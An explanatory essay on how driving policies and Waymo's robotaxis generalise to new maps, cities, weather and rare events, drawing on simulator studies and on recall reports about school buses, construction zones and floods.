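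*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) later measured how performance depends on the number of maps. It used *self-play*, in which a policy learns in traffic made up of copies of itself. In the tests reported below, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance from the car ahead.

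| Training maps | Score | Collisions at fault | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.296 | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 0.577 | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.842 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.876 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.893 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

The table probably shows how well the drivers cope with unfamiliar roads, since a driver trained on ten maps would be unlikely to crash in almost half its drives on those same maps. Most of the improvement comes from the first thousand maps. Increasing the number of maps from 100 to 1,000 reduces at-fault collisions by four-fifths, and increasing it to 50,000 reduces the remainder by only a third. The small rise between 10,000 and 50,000 could be due to chance.

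Recorded human driving partly made up for having fewer maps. Adding thirty minutes of it raised the score from 0.296 to 0.432 with ten maps and from 0.577 to 0.661 with 100. But 100 maps without human data still gave a higher score than ten maps with it. Three hours of recordings helped less than thirty minutes, so the benefit doesn't always grow with the number of examples.

Training on many artificial maps can still leave a driving agent unprepared for real traffic. *TrafficGen* (2022) trained agents on block-built maps in MetaDrive, PGDrive's successor, and tested them on real-world scenarios, where their success rate was "awful". According to the paper, they did badly because skills learned in such artificial scenes don't generalise to real ones. The artificial traffic followed hand-written rules, so it may have contributed to the failure as much as the roads did.

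### Eight maps and 1.6 billion kilometres

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, also trained a policy on artificial roads, but it did very well on real ones. They used only eight maps, with 136 km of road in total, from the open-source driving simulator CARLA. By stretching, skewing and mirroring these, they made 128 variants. Most of the variety came from the traffic. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users on a map, all controlled by the same network, and randomised the following:

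- *Bodies.* Road users were between 0.8 and 7 metres long, from the size of a pedestrian to that of a small lorry, and differed in how strongly they responded to steering and throttle.
- *Aims.* Each had its own destination and its own penalties for collisions, red lights and uncomfortable driving. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic.
- *Traffic lights.* Each light changed at its own random intervals. Some lights were missing, and in a fifth of the runs none worked at all.
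- *Mistakes.* Up to 5% of drivers sometimes failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason.

The policy receives information about its own vehicle and penalties but not about those of other drivers, so it must handle drivers whose intentions it can't observe. It trained for 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000 at the researchers' price per kilometre.

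Unprotected left turns were among the last skills to appear. In one scenario, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights. At first the policy managed only the right turn. It later managed left turns and U-turns too, but the drivers did not all become reliable until the end of training. In this kind of traffic, a right turn involves fewer conflicts with other vehicles, so it depends less on predicting what they will do.

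The researchers then tested this one policy, without further training, on several closed-loop benchmarks, in which the driver's actions determine what it meets next. The earlier results come from systems trained or designed for the benchmark they were tested on.

| Benchmark | Roads | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA leaderboard routes | CARLA's artificial towns | 93 | 90 |
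| LAV | CARLA's artificial towns | 99 | 94 |
| Longest6 | CARLA's artificial towns | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Several US cities | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The CARLA scores are weak evidence of how well the policy drives on new roads, because it had trained on variants of CARLA's own maps. The nuPlan and Waymax results are better evidence, since the policy had not trained on any real roads. However, these scenarios last only 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres. The researchers also devised the Waymax score themselves, and the recorded human drives reach at most 99.1 on it, which leaves little room to distinguish a good driver from an excellent one.

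Singapore drives on the left, but the policy had presumably practised driving on the left on the mirrored training maps. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that a policy trained only to drive on the right could manage there.

The policy also waits at red lights that last much longer than the ten-second maximum in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to its lack of memory. If nothing else changes, its input in the thirtieth second of a red light is the same as in the third, and so is its response. Waiting longer is therefore the same subproblem for this policy, though it might not be for one that keeps track of time.

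Gigaflow's enormous amount of practice may not be essential. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on the same nuPlan test with a thousandth as many training samples, although both methods needed similar amounts of computing because Gigaflow produces samples so quickly. Nearly equal scores on one benchmark don't show that the two policies would cope equally well with other roads and traffic.

### The same approach in Tartu

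In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them in a real car. The map has 436 km of lanes, over three times as much road as Gigaflow's eight maps. But the networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and were trained for much less time. One, a transformer, was trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving, and the other, a network with a memory, on 630 years.

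On CARLA's leaderboard routes, these policies scored 29 and 30, compared with 93 for the Gigaflow policy. The score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. The transformer completed 84% of the route on average but lost more than half of its possible score through infractions. On Waymax, however, it scored 96.4, almost as high as the Gigaflow policy.

Many of the infractions came from a difference between two sets of rules. The researchers inspected 110 red-light infractions. In about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car crossed the stop line. Their own simulator allows this, but CARLA penalises a car that hasn't fully entered the junction by then. In the other 16%, the car drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane. Training penalised cars for crossing the line at red, but the line covered only one lane.

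Stop signs caused a similar conflict. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the far more common give-way signs, so the researchers treated them all as give-way signs and set no penalty for driving past one. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched in CARLA, the car had no one to give way to. In another 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it caused a dangerous situation. The policies had largely learned to give way at stop signs, but not to stop when the road was empty.

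Some failures did involve driving skill. The cars sometimes stopped halfway round tight bends even though they had room to continue, perhaps because Tartu has few bends like those in CARLA. They also went the wrong way at junctions, often when stopped vehicles blocked the path to the next point on the route.

The transformer made far fewer mistakes in Tartu itself. It turned from the wrong lane in only one of the 128 scenarios where it had to change lanes before a turn. It treated pedestrians less consistently, since it had no reward for letting them cross. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it gave way in 85% of cases, usually by driving past behind them.

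Training on the roads where a car will drive therefore does not replace rewards that match the local rules, at least at this scale. Training on many real maps may still help. *TerraZero* (2026) generates new traffic scenarios on real maps from several sources and reports that policies trained this way generalise to other cities and datasets without any human examples. The method requires detailed maps with lanes, junction shapes and traffic-light timing, so it cannot train or test a policy in a city without such a map.

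### Grip and steering that the driver can't observe

A driver who is unsure of the grip can drive cautiously everywhere, or test the brakes for ice and adjust. A simulator can also supply otherwise hidden values directly, as Gigaflow does when it gives each driver the throttle and steering response of its own vehicle.

Sisask and colleagues hid these values. In each vehicle, they multiplied the policy's steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. CARLA controls its cars in a more complicated way than the training simulator, and the training didn't model that difference, but practice with small, random errors was enough to prepare the policies for it. This is good evidence that varying a listed factor can help with one that designers haven't modelled,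 when both call for the same correction.

They also varied grip, with friction coefficients from 0.7 to 1.3. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop when the coefficient is 0.7, not counting reaction time. On ice, where the coefficient is roughly 0.1, the same car needs 98 metres. The simulation of Tartu therefore doesn't include icy roads, so success in it would be weak evidence of an ability to drive there in January.

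The transformer acts only on the current situation, so it can't compare its last action with the result. It has to drive in a way that is safe across the whole range of possible stopping distances. That is reasonable when the distance varies between 8 and 14 metres, but very slow if it might be 98. In PGDrive, drivers trained with a friction coefficient of 0.6 generalised better than those trained with 1.0. A driver trained on a slippery road brakes early enough for a dry one, though it may waste time there.

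In work published in 2019, engineers at Stanford University tried to make real cars adjust to the road's grip while driving. Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* describes a control system that uses data from the car's recent manoeuvres, so nobody has to enter the friction value. The engineers trained a neural network on 200,000 trajectories calculated from physics, and on real driving at a Californian racetrack and an icy test track near the Arctic Circle.

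On the racetrack, a Volkswagen performed about as well with the network as with a physics-based controller, although only the physics-based controller had explicit information about friction. In simulation, the network outperformed the physics-based controller on both high and low friction, and did particularly well when the two were mixed. This may be because a fixed estimate of grip is least useful when the surface keeps changing. According to Stanford News, however, the network performed poorly in conditions outside its experience. It had learned to recognise the level of grip only within a familiar range.

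In *Adapting to Unseen Driving Conditions Using Context-Aware Neural Networks*, Abdulquddos (2022) divided a network into a skill module that drives and a context module that makes the network sensitive to changes in the conditions. Abdulquddos evolved the networks by repeatedly keeping and varying the best performers in a population. They trained in the CARLA simulator on a track with gentle bends while the engine's power and the steering response varied. The test track had much sharper bends, and the cars again had altered engines and steering.

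The network with both modules consistently did better than either module alone on speed and safety taken together. This fits the idea that recognising the conditions and driving in them are different subskills, and that a driver needs both. But the combined network is also larger, which may explain some of its advantage. The test changed factors that the designer chose in advance, and didn't include anything like a burst tyre or a trailer.

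### Conditions that nobody programmed

PGDrive can put a roundabout after a fork even if no driver met that combination in training, but it can't produce a flock of sheep unless a programmer adds one. Its tests measure how well drivers handle new combinations of known parts, and theory predicts that they can succeed when the parts interact in limited ways. The tests can't measure how often a driver will fail because something is missing from the simulator, even with millions of extra maps built from the same seven blocks.

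Tests designed by other people come closer to showing how a policy handles unfamiliar conditions. The recordings behind nuPlan and Waymax contain incorrect traffic-light signals and obstacles that appear at the last moment. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had modelled such errors only crudely, but their policy still did well. The test conditions were less new to the researchers, who repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and fixed faults in the simulator, which also improved the benchmark scores. For a stricter test, one team could choose the unusual conditions and keep them secret until another team had finished training its policy.

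Most of these policies also skip perception. Gigaflow supplies the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, and represents every fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle. The policy can therefore handle a sofa on the road as it would a stationary vehicle, provided that a camera system has detected the sofa and drawn a box round it. It would treat an empty plastic bag the same way, even though the car could safely drive over it. A stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt can't affect such a policy, because the policy receives no images. Fog, darkness and rain on a lens mainly affect perception, so good results in Gigaflow are weak evidence of how well a car would drive in bad weather.

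*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds back part of the perception task by training a policy on images. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws the view from the car but shows only boxes for road users, lines for the map and the state of the traffic lights. The paper argues that training images don't need to be realistic for robust driving, as long as they contain what the policy needs for planning. That is plausible for choosing a gap in traffic, but less plausible for telling a construction worker from a pedestrian when both are boxes.

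Another weakness is that simulated road users may be too much alike, whereas some real drivers are drunk, lost or looking at their phones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their policy travelled an average of 3 million km between incidents when every driver had safe settings. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. But in the simulated test, every other driver was also the Gigaflow policy, the researchers had removed the deliberate variation in how vehicles respond, and the traffic lights followed their usual cycle.

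Copies of one policy can also develop habits that work only among themselves. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and one coming from a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one case. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning which car has priority. In CARLA, where other software controls the traffic, the same policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and came face to face with an oncoming one. Both cars braked in time but then stayed stopped.

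*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since a policy that earns high rewards among copies of itself may be unpredictable to people. The paper adds a reward for driving as a separate model of human drivers would. This should help with priority at a side road, where people mostly follow the same convention. It will help less in situations that are rare in recordings of human driving, because the model of human drivers has had few examples of them to learn from.

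## What carries over when automated cars meet new cities, weather and rare events?

Sivak and Schoettle (2015) argued in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* that experience in easy conditions doesn't prepare self-driving vehicles for harder ones. Graduated licensing for teenagers in the United States is based on the idea that such experience does prepare people. Teenagers first drive with an adult beside them, then alone under restrictions, such as a ban on night driving, and only later get a full licence.

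They argued that a self-driving vehicle either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't, and that experience elsewhere doesn't help if the new situation demands different capabilities. They gave three examples. New drivers aren't allowed to use a phone because controlling the car takes all their attention, but a computer doesn't have this problem even on its first mile. Driving by day doesn't make a vehicle better at driving itself at night, when it needs sensors that work in the dark. Driving in good weather doesn't by itself make it better in bad weather.

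That last condition makes the claim almost true by definition. If two situations require no capabilities in common, experience of one can't help with the other. The claim is informative only if day and night, or sunshine and snow, really do require different capabilities. Sivak and Schoettle's own account suggests that day and night mostly don't, since they say night driving takes everything that good daytime driving takes, plus suitable sensors. In that case, night driving contains a large subproblem identical to daytime driving and a small new one. More daytime practice will never make the car fit for the night, but engineers who have built a good daytime driver have already solved most of the problem of night driving.

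People may seem to transfer driving skills to new conditions more readily than automated cars, partly because they start with more relevant abilities and experience. A teenager learning to drive can already see at night, and has walked on ice and watched other people drive in the rain. Graduated licensing is poor evidence that people transfer what they learn, because any fall in crashes after a state introduced it could come from keeping beginners off the road at the most dangerous times. Experience can also be a handicap, as it is for a French driver in Britain who is used to driving on the right.

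The 2015 claim was also about a vehicle with fixed capabilities. Companies now keep updating the software using data from whole fleets, so a more useful question is how much new data, mapping and equipment they need for each new set of conditions.

### Limits on where a car may drive

An *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, describes its cars as "Level 4". The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), explains that a Level 4 system does all the driving and needs no human ready to take over, but only in restricted areas or conditions. If something fails, the system should bring the car to a safe stop by itself. *Waymo Is Banned From California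 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas but had offered freeway rides in only five.

Sivak and Schoettle thought a restricted licence would make sense for automated cars that could handle only some conditions. A maker that was confident in its cars except at night and in snow could get a licence that excluded both, then apply for a full one after improving the hardware or software.

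An operational design domain can list only conditions that somebody thought of. The standard ISO 21448 deals with dangers that remain when every component works as designed, such as software mistaking a white lorry for bright sky when the camera has no fault. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the system or restricting its use, and look for unknown ones through varied testing. Because testing can't find them all, developers also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, which is difficult if the distribution of events has a heavy tail.

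### A year of preparation for Denver

Waymo's expansion to Denver gives some idea of what a new city requires. In July, ten months after the company arrived, *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported that driverless rides were weeks away. *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* (Hindustan Times) describes months of mapping roads, training the driving system, building local teams and talking to residents. The service was to cover only some neighbourhoods at first, and only Waymo's employees could ride. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that it began opening to the public in September.

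By Waymo's count, its cars had already driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. A person who moves to Denver can drive there on the first day. But the length of Waymo's preparation doesn't show how little carried over, since hiring staff and meeting residents take time however well the cars drive. A better measure would compare the miles of local driving the cars needed to become safe enough with the miles they needed in Waymo's first city.

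Snow is a closer test of the 2015 claim. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says that the company's cars already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that the company is preparing them for snow with the same systematic approach. Part of what carries over is therefore the engineers' method, as distinct from anything the car learned about rain that helps it cope with snow.

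Denver's winter was warm and dry while Waymo was testing there. In Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, the company says this didn't matter, because whatever one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet, and other vehicles had driven in heavy snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast. Sivak and Schoettle could accept this claim about transfer from one snowy city to another, since they denied only that practice in one kind of weather helps in a different kind. To refute them, Waymo would have to show that a system with long experience of rain needs less practice in snow than a system without that experience.

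PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) describes what Waymo was still adjusting after tests in six places. The company was changing how it charges the cars in the cold, learning how each city clears and closes its roads, and improving its choice of stopping places. A passenger who arrives beside a snowbank can press a button to make the car pull further ahead. None of these adjustments concerns grip or the detection of other vehicles, which suggests that the basic driving skills carried over fairly well. But Waymo chose which adjustments to mention. In addition, in Philadelphia a person sat behind the wheel and the street in the video was freshly ploughed.

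The equipment changed too, as Denver's first robotaxi was the Ojai, a new minivan with sensors and software designed partly for snow. This fits Sivak and Schoettle's emphasis on hardware only loosely, because San Diego, where it hardly ever snows, also started with only Ojais, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). At the end of November 2026, the Denver service had not yet carried the public through a full winter.

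RTTNews lists six cities where Tesla offers driverless rides, all in Texas or Florida, so those rides provide little evidence of how the cars handle snow. Waymo plans to open in London and Munich. London will be the more interesting test, because the cars will have to drive on the left after learning from a great deal of driving on the right.

### What the crash figures cover

Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, in figures quoted by NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The figures Potter quotes a year later are 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. These are company figures, but NPR notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*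 (2026), the Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of Waymo accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

A falling overall crash rate doesn't show that the cars do equally well in new cities. Suppose a company drives only in old cities and has one crash per million miles. Its rate there then improves to 0.8, while a tenth of its driving moves to new cities, where the rate is 1.6. The overall rate is now 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.88, which is 12% lower than before, even though the cars crash twice as often in the new cities as in the old ones. Separate figures for the first months in each city would show the difference.

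The average also depends on which conditions Waymo chooses to drive in. If a company withdraws its cars from a flood-prone road during a storm, it avoids crashes, but the cars do not get any better at driving through storms. Withdrawing them is sensible for passenger safety, but it makes the record weaker evidence of how well the cars drive in general.

### School buses

In most of the United States, drivers going in either direction must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop sign extended, unless a barrier divides the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed such buses in Austin and Atlanta. The company explained one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

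Waymo's cars could recognise a school bus and stop for it. They also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Because of the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

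The system therefore had the subskill of stopping for a school bus, but a second subskill, making way, overrode it. A car should make way when a bus is trying to move, but not when it is letting children off. The two rules had worked together until the engineers changed a third part of the system, the predictions that one of the rules relied on.

The fix Waymo installed on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 was supposed to make them prioritise staying stopped for a school bus. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Austin school district had counted 23 violations by late January and that violations continued after the fix. The NTSB investigated one from 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a Waymo employee in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The bus had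 its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, but the employee answered "No" and the car drove past.

In this case the car stopped and requested help, as we would want from a system that is uncertain. The immediate failure was the person's wrong answer, although the request might have been unnecessary if the car had been better at recognising buses. The car was one of six vehicles that passed the stopped bus, and people were driving the other five.

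NHTSA has since asked whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

The company also says that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, it points to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. This comparison is useless without knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. For example, if Waymo's cars accounted for one in 500 of these encounters, average human drivers in their place would commit about 20 violations a year. The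 district recorded 23 by Waymo's cars in about half a school year, so Waymo would be doing worse than people. If its cars accounted for one encounter in 100, Waymo would be doing much better than people.

### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones on American freeways produced the clearest case in 2026 of a failure that came back after a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the first incidents, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) describes the later ones.

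| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past signs for closed ramps into construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes; Waymo stops using freeways |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and, from 25 June, returns to freeways |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
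| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles bans Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, with no finished repair |

In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise the closure signs, so a perceptual subskill was missing or too weak. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If priority was the problem, the case resembles the school bus one, because steering away from a hazard is normally right but not when it takes the car among people repairing the road.

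The June update addressed both explanations by improving the recognition of construction zones, raising their priority, and making cars slow down when they might be in one. The new incidents show that the update wasn't enough, but not which part of it failed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that one car also tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Seven cars made much the same mistake on a single day, though Potter quotes Waymo's description of the episodes as largely isolated. Waymo says that the construction-zone encounters on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. When thousands of cars run the same software, a weakness in it can affect any car that meets the same conditions.

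### A flooded road and a hidden police officer

Sivak and Schoettle's 2015 paper uses a photograph of a flooded road as an example of something a computer would find hard to recognise. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio recognised a flooded road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Ferrell (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

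The car had the subskill that worried Sivak and Schoettle, but didn't use its result to stop. The defect affected only faster roads (this one had a 40 mph limit), possibly because stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, so the software may have needed stronger evidence to stop there. Slowing down is a good response to a puddle, and the car seems to have extended it to a flood, where it doesn't work.

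Another failure depended on memory. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. According to the fuller account of Waymo's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the officer had signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

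The car could recognise a hand signal and detect whether a junction looked empty, but it apparently could not treat an instruction as still in force when the person who gave it was out of sight. Neither a test with a visible officer nor one with a blocked view and no officer would have revealed this. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

Drivers also have to allow for people they haven't seen yet. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. The NTSB gives the car's speed as 17 mph, and Waymo says it braked to under 6 mph before the impact. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted very well. But the comparison starts both drivers at the same speed, so it doesn't account for a careful person who might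 have slowed down earlier because children were about. NHTSA is examining how the cars should behave near schools at such times.

### When every car needs help at once

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock (International Business Times UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*). Waymo said at the time that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut led to so many requests that some cars had to wait for an answer.

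On this account, the cars had the necessary subskill, and asking for confirmation would have caused little trouble at a single broken light. The system broke down because so many lights failed at once. To use invented numbers, suppose that each of 500 cars normally asks for help once every five hours, and that each answer takes a minute. The company gets 100 requests an hour, which two people can handle. If a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, the company gets 3,000 requests an hour and needs fifty people.

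A test of one car at one dead light can't reveal this problem, because it depends on how many other cars need help at the same moment. A storm or a big public event could have the same effect. Hindustan Times reports that during the Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco, several Waymo cars were stuck in traffic until their batteries ran out.

### Which remedies reach beyond one failure?

A *specific fix* works best when one identifiable subskill is missing. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with objects such as chains and gates, because the software sometimes failed to detect them. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that the company updated every affected car by the end of 2024. Better detection of thin barriers is a single fix that should help with chains in any city.

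It is harder to repair conflicts between subskills one at a time. If a car has 20 rules about when to stop, give way or move aside, they form 190 pairs, and any pair might conflict in some situation. Ranking the school-bus rule above the rule about blocking settles one pair. Koopman observes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December 2025 recall did not fully solve even the school-bus problem. The later violations may not have had the same cause, since one followed a wrong answer from a person.

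The simulator experiments with connected road blocks suggest that wider training can help if it includes the combinations that cars handle badly. Driving in Minneapolis snow may prepare the fleet for snow in Denver, but it is unlikely to teach a car what to do when a lorry hides a police officer. Engineers still have to decide which combinations to collect or simulate.

Driving models that reason in language, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo, produce a written account of the situation along with a path for the car. General knowledge about floods, children and police officers might help these models in situations absent from the driving data. It could have helped in San Antonio, where the car needed to connect possibly deep water with the need to stop. But a model can also reason clearly and still get its priorities wrong, as in "I am blocking a bus, so I should move", which is close to what Waymo's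 software did without language. The written account also may not determine the path. Engineers would have to test this by altering the text and checking whether the path changes.

*Operating limits* can work before anyone understands the cause of a failure. Waymo imposed new limits on the day of the San Antonio flood, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads that might flood. Taking the cars off freeways removes the risk from closed freeway lanes, though passengers lose the service. Limits are less dependable when the operator has to predict the danger. The April limits covered faster roads at risk of flooding, but CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

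*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. It depends on the car asking for help when it should and on the person answering correctly and in time. Three cases above show how each of these conditions can fail. The car in San Antonio detected the danger but drove on, the employee in Michigan gave the wrong answer, and some answers came late during the San Francisco power cut.

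### Does unrestricted driving need general intelligence?

Some people think that limits and remote helpers will be necessary until machines have general intelligence. In *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, kraemahz (2022) asks whether a car could match people on any road without artificial general intelligence (AGI). kraemahz accepts that existing methods can follow lanes and avoid obstacles in restricted urban areas, but argues that elsewhere a car has to predict people who may be trying to trick it. They might box it in, throw paint at its sensors or dress up as road workers to steal its cargo. The car also has to cope with sinkholes, landslides and crumbling road edges. kraemahz argues that a driver that only follows the rules would do worse than a person in such situations.

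One commenter replied that people aren't especially good at handling these attacks either, and asked what a human driver would do if somebody stood in front of the car. The commenter proposed teaching cars the rules that people actually follow, which differ from the written ones. Developers had been trying this for years. Sivak and Schoettle describe an early Google car that kept circling a roundabout because that seemed safest, and later software that cut corners and edged into junctions as people do. Another commenter pointed out that driving requires only the kinds of decision that people make within a few seconds, so a car doesn't need many of the abilities that make up general intelligence.

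That second reply is right about much of driving but not all of it. A driver who finds the road flooded may need to work out whether another route exists, whether the water is rising and whether to turn back. A car can stop while it works this out, if it is somewhere safe. How much intelligence the car needs therefore depends on how often stopping is acceptable.

*Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, describes how a company can reduce its cars' need to generalise. It can confine them to a small area, record every sign and traffic light on a map, agree with the city on how to update the map for roadworks, and have a remote operator deal with unknown objects. People then work out in advance, for example, that a speed limit posted between a freeway and its exit applies only to the exit. But even planned changes can be missed,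 as the construction zones that Waymo's cars entered in Phoenix had all been scheduled.

Waymo's cars have driven a very long way in many cities without anything like general human intelligence. This doesn't show that unrestricted driving is possible without it, because people still do some of the work that requires broader intelligence. They map each city, decide when a storm is too dangerous, respond to the cars' requests for guidance, and take the whole fleet off the freeway when something goes wrong.

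Waymo's failures don't support the opposite conclusion either. School buses, roadworks, floods, police officers and power cuts are familiar hazards, and none of the cases above required a solution that nobody had thought of. Five human drivers drove past the bus in Austin despite having general intelligence. Better evidence would come from tracking how much local mapping and remote help the cars need per mile as they enter new cities, provided the limits on where they drive don't get tighter. If the cars' own abilities were becoming broad enough for unrestricted driving, both should fall towards zero.
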